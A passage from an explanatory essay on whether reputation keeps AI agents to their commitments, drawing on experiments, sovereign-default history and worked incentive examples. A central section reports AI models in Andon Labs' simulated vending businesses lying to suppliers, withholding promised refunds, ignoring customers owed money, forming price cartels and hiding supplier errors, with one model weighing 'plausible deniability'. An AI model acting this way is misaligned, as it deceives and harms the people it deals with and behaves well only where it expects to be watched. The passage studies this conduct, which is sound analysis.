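| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Ezal, as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the harmful act explained about 13 percent of the variation in how people rated the groups, and ratings didn't fall significantly more for chatbots or for humans. In the second, one AI's act made people think worse of all AIs, while one human's act hardly changed what they thought of humanity. That difference explained about 4 percent of the variation.

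The double standard that Manoli and colleagues describe is in how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally (3.61) than others rated humans in general after reading about a human's sabotage (4.15). People may already have known enough about humans for one more bad example to make no difference. If so, each new scandal may hurt opinions of AIs less as people gain experience with them.

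The ratings of the assistant itself matter more for an agent with many counterparts. The participants weren't its victims, yet they rated it much more likely to do other wrongs, including breaking the law and harming people. General reputation requires judgments to spread in this way, to people the agent hasn't harmed and to other kinds of conduct. The experiment doesn't show whether participants would judge the same agent as harshly if they met it under another company's name or had reason to think it would treat them better than its victims.

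Later work supports the broad finding but does not exactly repeat the experiment. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used several prediction algorithms, and a poor one made them less willing to use unrelated ones. The paper itself examines whether people who use a single AI system for several tasks revise their beliefs about its accuracy as much as the evidence justifies.

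People may revise their view of an AI agent too much after one breach. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study that found people conclude too much when an AI fails at something easy for humans. A person who can't do a simple sum is probably bad at harder ones, but an AI's abilities don't follow the same order. Customers might make a similar mistake about honesty. A shop assistant who forgets a twenty-dollar refund three times is probably dodging it, whereas an AI agent might have lost the request and still be reliable with large orders. If customers judge the agent as they would the assistant, they will lose more trust in it over a small lapse than they should.

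### What happens if people blame all AIs

An agent has a reason to keep its word if breaking it once makes other people trust that agent less. That reason can weaken if people respond by trusting AI in general less, because the agent's rivals then share the damage.

Suppose an AI shop gains 1 unit of profit by keeping a refund it owes, and news of this leads customers to withdraw business worth 100 units. If they avoid only that shop, it loses 100 to gain 1, so it pays the refund. If they can't tell AI shops apart and avoid 200 equally large ones alike, the guilty shop loses only 0.5 and does better to keep the money. The 199 innocent shops lose the other 99.5.

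An honest shop's good record also protects it less. Suppose that in each period there is a 10 percent chance that another AI's scandal drives the shop's customers away for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, its effective discount factor falls to 0.81, and a customer who brings in 1 unit per period is worth about 4.3 units to it instead of 9. It would then break promises it used to keep, such as one it could gain 5 units by breaking. A few dishonest agents could therefore make calculating agents less reliable across a whole market.

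The experiments suggest that people don't judge all AIs as harshly as the guilty one. In the second experiment by Manoli and colleagues, participants rated the guilty AI 2.79 points worse and AIs in general 1.10 points worse, or about 40 percent as much. An honest agent would still look better than a guilty one, though worse than before.

If blame for a breach spreads across shops, a large developer has a stronger reason than any single shop to prevent cheating. If its models ran 80 of the 200 shops, it would bear 40 percent of the damage from a breach by any of them, and more if customers blamed its model in particular.

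Honest agents could also explain to customers how they differ from dishonest ones, since Longoni and colleagues found that people generalized less from one algorithm to another when told that the two had little in common. But a company that had cheated some of its customers could use the same explanation, for example by reassuring its large clients that the assistant that refused refunds had different instructions from theirs.

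### Governments that default and governments that confiscate

Psychological experiments measure opinions just after people read a story, while the history of government borrowing covers decades of decisions involving real money. If a default makes everyone stop trusting a government, as in Cole and Kehoe's model, we would expect the government to default on its lenders and confiscate foreign companies' property at the same time.

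Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, tested whether one breach affects a government's whole reputation, using records of defaults on private foreign lenders and seizures of foreign companies' property from 1929 to 2004. They first built a model in which a government earns a reward, such as future investment, for honoring its contracts. When the rewards for honoring debt and for respecting property were independent, a government could lose one and keep the other. When honoring only one kind of contract earned a sixth of the reward for honoring both, the simulated government almost always broke both at once.

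Governments have mostly defaulted on foreign loans and seized foreign investments at different times. Defaults were most common in the 1930s and the 1980s, while seizures peaked in the 1970s. Lending made up a growing share of what countries owed to foreigners until the mid-1980s, and direct investment and shares became more important after the debt crisis. This shift is what one would expect if investors who had seen one kind of promise broken were still willing to rely on the other.

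Over the whole period, however, the two kinds of breach, default and seizure, went together. Nearly 70 percent of countries had either done both at some point or done neither. Tomz and Wright calculate a chi-squared statistic of 28, so a link this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. In *Sovereign defaults and expropriations*, Eden, Kraay and Qian (2012) found the same pattern in developing countries since the 1970s. The two breaches occurred in the same countries in the long run but were uncorrelated in the short run. They also found little evidence that a recent default made a seizure more likely, or the reverse.

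The timing counts against full spillover, but it doesn't rule out a weaker kind. Governments may have seized investments in the 1970s and defaulted on loans in the 1980s because direct investment made up more of what they owed in the first decade and loans made up more in the second. They may also have had different reasons for each breach, since a fixed debt is hardest to pay in a recession and a foreign company's profits are most tempting in a boom. The dates also don't show directly how lenders or companies reacted. To see that, one would have to follow what oil companies did after a government defaulted on its bonds.

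The long-run link is the more worrying result for an AI agent's clients. A client who hears that an agent has cheated its suppliers might see that it still pays its clients and feel safe. If agents resemble governments, she could be safe this year but still be cheated within the next ten. The comparison is loose because poverty or weak courts could lead a country to commit both breaches, while nothing so obvious would link an AI agent's treatment of suppliers to its treatment of clients. A shared set of weights might link them if the developer left it unchanged, but few models are likely to stay in use for as long as these records cover.

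### Larger breaches and fading memories

Governments that default often still repay part of what they owe, and those that impose larger losses on lenders pay higher interest afterwards. This is puzzling because a government that has cancelled more of its debt should find the rest easier to pay. Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Partial Default*, explain the pattern with a model that has two types of government. The committed type keeps its promises unless misfortune forces it to default on part of its debt. The opportunistic type defaults whenever that suits it. Lenders can't see which type they face or whether the misfortune was real.

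If a large default damaged a government's reputation no more than a small one, every opportunistic government would choose the large one. Lenders would notice that large defaults came mostly from opportunists and would have less trust in any government that made one. In equilibrium, the extra damage to an opportunistic government's reputation exactly offsets the benefit of escaping more debt, so it is indifferent between the two.

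Suppose lenders think a government is equally likely to be committed or opportunistic. If both types make small defaults equally often, a small default leaves the chance that the government is committed at 50 percent. If opportunists make large defaults four times as often as committed governments do, a large default lowers that chance to 20 percent. By the same reasoning, customers might forgive a shop that refunds fifteen dollars out of twenty after a bad month, but not one that refunds five.

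The damage also fades. In *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (2018), an earlier model by the same economists, a government that has recently defaulted pays less interest the longer it goes without defaulting again. An AI agent's reputation could recover the same way, perhaps faster if its developer released a new version that customers saw as a fresh start.

The data behind the first model can be interpreted another way. Fourakis (2022) notes that governments that have recently restructured their debts pay more to borrow, even after allowing for economic and political conditions, but asks whether default ruined their reputations or bad reputations made borrowing so expensive that they defaulted. Similarly, suppliers who distrusted an AI shop could demand payment in advance, leaving it without the cash for refunds.

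Amador and Phelan's results concern a single kind of promise. People who buy a government's bonds after a default may not have lost money in it, so the higher interest suggests that distrust spreads to new parties making the same kind of deal. It doesn't show that distrust spreads to employees or foreign companies. For the shop, the closest parallel is a new customer who hears about the unpaid refund, not a supplier or a large client with a different kind of contract.

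### Whether clients would leave

None of this evidence records customers leaving an AI agent because of how it treated someone else. Longoni and colleagues came nearest when they asked people whether they would apply for public benefits if they needed them. In three experiments, some participants read about an algorithm that had failed and others read about a person who had. The first group was less willing to apply to another algorithm than the second was to apply to another person, by 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations. But participants only said what they would do, and a family that needed the money might apply anyway.

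A marketplace where AI agents run many shops could provide better evidence. Suppose an agent wrongly refused refunds to small customers, and some of its large clients heard about it well before others. Researchers could compare how many clients in each group left or reduced the amounts they entrusted to the agent over the following months. They could make the same comparison for other shops using the same model, and for shops using a different one, to find out what the clients blamed. The clients would have to differ from the victims in some way that might make them feel safe, such as size, country or type of contract.

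Such a study would need to be very large, because losing even one bystander out of 1,000 counterparts can be enough to deter an agent, as in the earlier example. If news of the breach raised the share of clients leaving each month from 5 percent to 5.1 percent, researchers would need about 750,000 clients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only a large platform would have that many, and it might not want to publish the result.

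## How AI agents treat customers and suppliers in simulated businesses

How an agent treats people it could replace is easier to study than whether bystanders would leave, because researchers can put a model in charge of a simulated shop and read everything it writes. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has done this with more than sixty models.

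### One vending machine for one year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds wholesalers online, orders from them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. It pays a $2 daily fee, and its run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The instructions tell the agent to maximize its profits and say that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

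The agent can replace nearly all its counterparts. Each customer buys a drink or a snack, and an unhappy one may write to demand a refund. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to substitute worse goods for the ones they offered. Even a reliable supplier can go out of business, so the agent must always be ready to find another.

In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon scores each one separately. An agent can replace its customers and suppliers but not its rivals, which stay for the whole year.

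### Whether a cheated customer can warn anyone

How to interpret the results depends on whether the simulated customers can damage an agent's reputation. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as examples of what determines sales. It doesn't list how the agent treated earlier customers, and it describes no reviews or other way for one customer to warn the next. Since these are only examples, there could be a hidden penalty for treating customers badly, but it can't be very large, because one model that paid almost no refunds still finished close behind the winner.

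Suppliers don't seem to share information with each other. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount and the supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them.

If refusing a refund has no effect on later sales, an agent that only maximized profit and understood the simulation would never pay one. An agent that does pay may value keeping its word, may have learned in training that shops give refunds, or may wrongly expect customers to punish a refusal.

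Vending-Bench therefore tests an agent's character more than the effect of reputation. Its customers apparently have no way to share their opinions of the agent, so cheating shows what the agent is willing to do without that pressure. It isn't evidence against the view that many counterparts keep an agent to its commitments by sharing their opinions of it.

### Refunds promised and never sent

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged just over $8,000 in five runs of a simulated vending business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It promised customers refunds that it never sent. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars, the website Claude World reports. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists lying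 about refunds among several deceptive practices found in Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.6 also got a 40 percent discount from a supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had bought from competitors too, and it placed only one more order with this supplier. Suppliers offer discounts like that in the hope of future business, so Opus 4.6 got the benefit of a lasting relationship while treating the supplier as replaceable. The supplier could find this out only when the orders stopped.

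When Andon tested Opus 4.8 in May, it found no sign of the deception it had seen in the earlier models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often. It was also much worse at running the business, sending fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership" from a supplier.

Andon Labs thought that Opus 4.8 turned down unethical plans mainly to avoid the consequences. Before joining one cartel, it considered whether a rival might report it, since the simulation included a tool for reporting unfair behavior. It decided that the rules didn't forbid its plan and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

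This is close to Cole and Kehoe's distinction between normal and honest governments. A rival who received a polite refusal from each model couldn't have told the models apart. Andon could try because it had their written reasoning, though such reasoning doesn't always accurately explain why a model acts.

### Fable 5 and the risk of detection

Claude Fable 5, which Andon tested in June, went back to inventing rival quotes. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

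Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to make it. Andon speculates that the model's limits depended less on how much harm an act would do than on how easily someone could detect it. For example, a bluff about a rival's price is harder to catch than a false insurance claim.

If Andon is right, a counterpart can rely on such an agent only where she can check what it did, as with the calculating agent in the refund model.

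The evidence is thin, however, and Andon warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Insurance fraud also differs from a bluff in other ways. It is a well-known crime that Anthropic may have trained the model to refuse, while people routinely bluff about other offers when they haggle. But this doesn't explain why Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and illegal and then, later in the same run, considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". The reference to deniability is the best sign that the risk of detection affected its choice. A proper test would keep the act the same and vary only the chance of discovery, for example by telling half the agents that wholesalers show each other their emails.

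### Opus 5 and the broken truces

In July, Andon ran six Arena games between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs but not which ones. Over the six games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 never lied to customers directly but deliberately ignored emails from people it owed money.

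In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring these emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) and that there was no clear penalty. This is the same calculation as in the refund case, but with no expected loss. It suggests that a visible penalty might have changed the agent's decision, though one remark doesn't show how large the penalty would have to be.

Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Inc. Russia describes one of these truces, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

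GPT-5.6 Sol had a strong incentive to cut its price because customers in the Arena nearly always buy the cheapest drink. If the three machines would otherwise have shared the customers equally, a one-cent cut lowered its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64 but gave it the chance to sell three times as many bottles. The advantage lasted a day, until Opus 5 matched the price. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified for breaking the agreement.

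Agents in the Arena could complain like this throughout the year, but the management never acted on a complaint. It answered each one with the same automated message, which said it might or might not act.

Customers gained from the 11 broken truces, because the truces were agreements to keep prices high. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games, so it may have had more agreements to break. The truces are still relevant because each agent had only two rivals and couldn't replace either. The agents broke their word even though these rivals could retaliate within a day. Being hard to replace evidently wasn't enough to protect a counterpart when the agent could gain so much by undercutting it.

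### Different conduct from similar models

GPT-6 Astra had the best average of any model in Andon Labs' results up to September, at $15,515, and Andon reports that it never lied. Because models often misremember prices, Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it could draw on as it wrote) or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

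The rule excludes honest mistakes, but it may miss lies by a model that doesn't write down its reasoning. It also applies only to statements, so it doesn't count Opus 5 leaving refund emails unanswered, or an agent sincerely promising a refund and later changing its mind. Astra's clean record is therefore better evidence that it told suppliers the truth than that it paid every customer it owed. The record is also short, and a model that lied in one run out of three would have roughly a one in ten chance of getting through five or six runs without a lie.

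In September, Andon tested three newer models in six solo runs each and four Arena games against one another. GPT-6 Sol, which costs about an eighth as much to run as Astra, averaged $14,428. It was the first GPT model Andon had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods suppliers hadn't charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

Opus 5.5 considered colluding with its rivals about thirty times and decided against it every time. But it refused refunds to customers and lied to suppliers, and it sometimes constructed the lies carefully. In one run it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged it lower prices for months, when it had used that distributor for about three weeks. It calculated the false prices by multiplying what it had paid by about 0.79.

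Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, refused most refunds and lied to suppliers and rivals. When suppliers sent it the same shipment twice, it hid the mistake and recorded doing so as a policy in its notes. Because this was a policy, a supplier who learned of one hidden shipment could reasonably expect the agent to treat every other supplier the same way.

Someone who knew only that Opus 5.5 had rejected thirty cartels might have wrongly expected it to pay refunds, and someone who trusted GPT-6 Sol because of Astra's record would have trusted a model that lies. Downs and Jones argued that a state's conduct under one agreement may reveal little about its conduct under another. The results for Opus 5.5 give some support for applying this to AI agents, since the model treated its rivals much better than its suppliers in the same set of tests.

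### What the agents gained by cheating

Agents that lied to their suppliers didn't reliably earn more. The table gives average balances after a year of running a machine alone.

| Model | Average balance | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
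| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found |

The two models without known lies come first and last. The comparison can't isolate the effect of honesty, because these models also differ in how well they plan, negotiate and keep a machine stocked. A lie can pay on a given day, as the 40 percent discount did, but Astra's result shows that an agent can come first without lying. GPT-5.5 also did so in an Arena round. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson calls the model "basically clean" and says it won by offering lower prices.

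Opus 5 gained even less by refusing refunds. If it had refunded as much as GPT-5.6 Sol in the July games, it would have paid out about $108 more per game. That is roughly 1.5 percent of its final balance, which the Japanese technology site TechFeed puts at about $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol paid its refunds and still finished first with about $7,400. The comparison is rough because the two agents may not have received the same number of valid complaints.

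All of these agents could have made far more money by running the machine better. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, four times what Astra earned.

The sums were so small that paying them is only weak evidence about an agent's character. If an agent pays a $3 refund when it knows it would lose nothing by refusing, then *M*, Cole and Kehoe's measure of how much it minds breaking a promise, is at least $3, but this doesn't show whether it would also pay $3,000. Refusing is stronger evidence, because the agents that refused broke promises to customers to save very little money.

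### A refund due near the end of the year

One model reportedly skipped a refund because its run was nearly over. The theory of a known last period predicts this, because a customer who complains in the final week has no future business to withhold.

A single skipped refund could have causes other than the approaching end date, and an agent may cite that date as an excuse to keep the money. The pattern over a whole year would be more informative, though not always. An agent that reasoned backward from the last day would refuse refunds from the first day, and so would an agent that disregarded its customers' interests throughout. Opus 5 paid so little that it could be either. If a model paid refunds for ten months and then stopped, the approaching end would be the most likely reason. Andon could test this by hiding the end date from half of its agents and comparing how many valid requests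 each half paid in the final weeks.

### How far the simulation resembles business

The agents often knew that their customers weren't real. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Refusing three dollars to an invented person harms nobody, and a model that does so may be no more dishonest than a poker player who bluffs. According to Inc. Russia, Petersson responds that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that today's models can. That is a good reason not to dismiss the results, but it isn't evidence that the same models would cheat real customers. A model that suspects a test may also behave better than it would in an ordinary shop.

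The instructions push the agents towards profit and give little guidance on how to earn it. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety testing, reports that Mythos Preview faced even more pressure because its Arena instructions threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. A real company would probably add some rules, and these can improve behavior. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a separate test cited by TechRepublic, an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced every model's worst behavior. Requiring the agent to pay valid refunds might have a similar effect here, at least for models that follow their instructions.

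Five or six runs are also too few to rank most of the models. Opus 5 averaged only $245 more than Opus 4.7, and Andon gives margins of error of $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7. Andon's researchers have acknowledged that the tests are more a set of individual observations than a firm basis for comparing the models' reliability.

Andon is a business as well as an evaluator. It runs its own shops, benefits from the attention vivid examples attract, and chooses which of the thousands of messages in a run to publish. In its favor, it has repeatedly published unflattering results about the Claude models even though Anthropic is one of its partners. But a few quoted emails can't show how often each model cheats, which would require a count of every valid refund request and every claim to a supplier.

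### Andon's real shops

Andon's work with real customers began when Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let the staff talk it into steep discounts.

Sonnet 3.7's customers were colleagues who could easily tell one another how the shop had treated them. An agent protecting its profits wouldn't have given so much away, so this probably doesn't explain its generosity. Sonnet 3.7 was also a much older model than those that refused refunds in 2026. A later Claude agent, which ran a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke from overspending. Both agents failed through bad judgment, so neither case shows whether a competent agent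 would pay a refund it could safely withhold.

By August 2025, Andon had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Customers could write to the agents on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafés within a year of the first machine.

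Andon Market is a neighborhood shop in San Francisco that sells snacks, candles and books. Andon signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. The $100,000 would cover only about thirteen months of rent, so the shop would soon depend on its customers unless its owners helped. Shoppers can also warn their neighbors if Luna treats them badly, and Luna would need time to replace an employee who quit.

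Luna therefore faces some of the pressures that the simulation leaves out, but the founders also say that they monitor every interaction, and a customer with a complaint can pursue the company that signed the lease. If Luna pays its refunds, the reason might be its reputation or its owners' supervision. Andon could begin to separate the two by running the same model in the simulation with the same supervision and instructions, first with customers who can warn each other and then with customers who can't.

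## What would make breaches visible

A customer can warn her neighbors about an AI agent only if she knows that it cheated her. Most of the earlier examples assumed that news of a breach reached everyone. In practice, before a breach damages the agent's reputation, the victim has to notice it, someone has to attribute it to the right agent, and other counterparts have to hear about it and believe it.

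### From a broken promise to a damaged reputation

A customer who is owed a $20 refund may never check whether it arrived. If the agent sends her $18.50, she may miss the difference or take it for a fee. Even if she suspects the agent, $1.50 isn't worth the time it takes to complain. An agent that shortchanged a million customers this way would keep $1.5 million and might receive very few complaints. Many promises are also harder to check than a refund. Someone who asks an agent for the cheapest flight can't easily tell whether the agent chose one that pays it a commission.

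An agent that refunds a customer too little may have made an honest mistake, so a single case is weak evidence of a breach. A pattern would be stronger evidence, because honest mistakes should favor the customer about as often as the shop. If they did, the chance of 20 mistakes in a row all favoring the shop would be about one in a million. But each customer sees only her own refund, so only someone with the records of many customers could see the pattern.

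A victim who notices a breach may still blame the wrong party. She might blame the courier for a parcel the agent never sent, or the shop for a decision made by the model the shop uses. If the agent passed her request to other agents, each could blame another.

When a shop's agent breaks a commitment to a customer, few other customers are likely to hear of it, because most are strangers to her and her conversation with the agent was private. Those who do hear have only her word against the shop's, and they know that some people claim refunds they aren't owed. The agent could also keep most of its breaches quiet at little cost by promptly refunding only the customers who complain in public.

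A breach damages the agent's reputation only if every step happens, so the damage is rare when each step is unlikely. If each of the four steps happens one time in five, given the steps before it, one breach in 625 damages the agent's reputation.

### How likely detection has to be

The agent with 1,000 counterparts can gain 15 by cheating one of them, and its future business with all of them is worth 9,000. Under full spillover, it loses all 9,000 if the others find out. The expected loss is 9,000 times the chance of that happening, so cheating is unprofitable if the chance exceeds 15 in 9,000, or one in 600. At one in 625, the expected loss is only 14.4, so the agent cheats.

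One in 600 is a low threshold, and it falls as the number of counterparts grows. With a million counterparts, it would be one in 600,000. This is another way that having many counterparts can hold an agent to its commitments, as long as they all respond.

Deterring an agent requires a higher chance of exposure if it plans to cheat many people before any news gets out. It can lose its reputation only once, so each further breach adds less to its expected loss. In the mixed example, 500 of the promises had a temptation of 15, so breaking all of them would gain the agent 7,500. Deterring this requires at least an 83 percent chance that one or more of the breaches becomes known. If breaches are discovered independently, each must have roughly a one in 280 chance of discovery.

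### Why one complaint can't be enough

People sometimes report breaches that never happened, as when a customer misreads a bill or reports a parcel missing that a neighbor has taken in. Suppose each of the 1,000 counterparts has a 0.1 percent chance of making a false report in any period. At least one false report then arrives in about 63 percent of periods (1 − 0.999^1,000). If everyone left at the first report, an honest agent would keep its reputation for less than two periods on average.

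The agent would also have less reason to be honest, because however well it behaved, it would have only a 37 percent chance of keeping its reputation until the next period. Its effective discount factor would fall from 0.9 to about 0.33, and the value of each relationship from 9 to about 0.5. All 1,000 relationships together would then be worth about 500, far less than the agent could gain by cheating everyone. Rivals or customers who falsely accused the agent for gain would make this worse.

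Counterparts could wait for several reports before they act. If they left only when five or more arrived in the same period, false reports alone would drive them away about once in 275 periods. But this threshold would let the agent profit from small, repeated breaches. Suppose only one victim in ten complains. If the agent cheats one person, that breach drives counterparts away only if she complains and exactly four false reports arrive in the same period, which has a chance of about 0.15 percent. The expected loss is less than 14, so the agent gains by taking the 15, and it can do the same in every period. Cheating 100 people at once would still produce about ten complaints and end its reputation.

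Checking each complaint against payment and delivery records works better. If a checker rejected 99 percent of false complaints, a false one would get through only about once in 100 periods, so counterparts could act on a single confirmed breach.

A proper check may cost more than a twenty-dollar refund, but an auditor wouldn't need to check every complaint. If half of all victims complained and the auditor checked one complaint in 100 at random, each breach would have a one in 200 chance of being confirmed. That is enough to deter both the single breach and the plan to cheat 500 people, but only if one confirmed breach loses the agent nearly everyone's trust.

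### A simulated marketplace

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested whether a public record of breaches helps a market of language models. They told 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, to care only about their own gain. Each agent could produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and earned 3 for each unit of the other two that it consumed, so it had to trade. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds. Saboteurs that always cheated joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150, eventually making up 16 of the 34 traders.

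In the baseline version, agents could send messages and had a record of how their own trading partners had behaved. Seven other versions each added one mechanism. In the version with a global reputation, everyone could see a score for every agent. It started at 1 and changed after each trade:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for a completed trade and 0 for a defection. This score is forgiving. One defection lowers a perfect score to 0.9, and ten honest trades bring it back to about 0.97. An agent that cheated in every tenth trade would keep a score between about 0.85 and 0.94. The formula also ignores the size of a trade, so an agent could build up its score on small trades and then cheat on a large one.

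The table shows what the average honest agent earned over the 200 rounds.

| Mechanism | How it worked | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral party carried out the trade if both sides asked it to | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents could see scores, drop partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator warned, fined and suspended offenders | 1,288 |
| Baseline | Messages and memory only | 1,209 |
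| Contracts | Both sides signed terms, with a penalty of 6 for a breach | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone saw every agent's score | 1,105 |
| Complaints | An adjudicator ruled on complaints and fined offenders | 852 |
| Private sanctions | An agent could pay 1 to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

Ng and Shen compare the mechanisms by these earnings and don't give a cooperation rate for each, but they report that agents breached 21 percent of the contracts that fell due. Under mediation, 58 percent of trades went through the mediator, and the rest involved no defections.

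Honest agents earned about 9 percent less with a reputation score than without one, even though the simulation recorded every defection correctly. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance. In a later run under mediation, honest agents' earnings rose 14 percent after a clumsy attempt at sabotage, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs. The agents may also have learned little from the score, because each could trade with only seven to nine neighbors at the start and already had a record of how those neighbors had treated it. A shared score should help more in a shop whose customers buy once and know nothing about each other.

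Mediation prevents breaches rather than making them visible. Once both sides have handed a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat, so nobody has to notice a breach or persuade others that it happened. A customer could get similar protection by paying into an account that releases her money only when the parcel arrives, but someone would still have to decide whether it had arrived and contained what she ordered.

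The complaints system did badly even though the adjudicator had an accurate record of every trade. A victim paid 1 to complain and received 3 if the complaint succeeded, so a valid complaint was worth making. Agents rarely complained, which Ng and Shen attribute to the fee and the fine for an invalid complaint. This is discouraging for any system that relies on victims to complain, though people may respond differently from DeepSeek-V3.

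Ng and Shen also tried to break the mediated market with saboteurs that could talk. Honest agents dismissed accusations that the public record contradicted. The most effective saboteurs therefore cited real trades and added claims about a partner's motives, which nobody could check. They also made offers they never meant to honor. In the 50 rounds after these saboteurs arrived, honest agents traded with each other 29 percent less than when the saboteurs were simpler. An accurate record helps people judge reports only about the things it records.

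### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Even if everyone learns of a breach, the agent may be able to abandon its damaged name and start again under a new one, as it can in Gatta and colleagues' model. In their numerical examples, an agent with a perfect rating but only a quarter of a full record gets half the business it could have.

In an example from Gatta and colleagues, an agent can earn an honest fee of 6 percent of the money it handles or steal 70 percent of it. Suppose the agent handles $1,000 per period, has a discount factor of 0.9 and expects its reputation to change very slowly. Its honest fees of $60 per period, starting today, have a present value of $600, while stealing would bring in $700 at once.

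Suppose that starting again under a new name would cost the agent $500, net of what it would then earn. Theft would leave it with only $200, so it stays honest. If it handled $5,000 per period, theft and honest work would each be worth $3,000. Above $5,000 per period, it would gain more by stealing, so customers in this example are at risk from an agent with an excellent reputation but not from one with a modest reputation.

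The result depends on how patient the agent is. In general, temptation grows with reputation if the share the agent can steal exceeds its fee rate divided by (1 − *δ*), where *δ* is its discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, the honest fees on $1,000 per period are worth $1,200, which is more than the $700 the agent could steal, and the difference grows with the agent's business.

If an agent's identity can be traced to an accountable owner, starting again under a new identity is more expensive. If the cost rose from $500 to $2,000, the agent would stay honest until it handled $20,000 per period instead of $5,000. But a fixed cost only postpones the problem, because a successful agent will eventually handle enough money to make a breach worthwhile.

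A deposit that grows with the agent's business doesn't have this weakness. Suppose the agent must deposit 20 percent of the money it handles and forfeits the deposit if it steals. Theft then gains it $500 for every $1,000 it handles. If an honest agent could have earned 3 percent per period on the deposit elsewhere, the deposit costs it $6 per period, which reduces the value of honest work to $540. Honesty is still worth more than theft, whatever the agent's size. With these numbers, any deposit above about 14 percent would be enough.

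Deposits have other drawbacks. In the model, a larger deposit gives honest agents less reason to spend money on good service, because the extra business it brings is less profitable. Someone also has to decide when an agent has forfeited its deposit, and a false report could take an honest agent's money as well as its reputation.

Gatta and colleagues also compare two ways of treating an agent's record after it cheats. A marketplace can make the agent rebuild its reputation from nothing, or it can lower the agent's rating and keep its history. Cheating is generally profitable in more situations when the history is kept, because part of the reputation survives. The score in Ng and Shen's marketplace has this flaw, since an agent with a perfect record loses only a tenth of its score by cheating.

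### Identifiers and activity records

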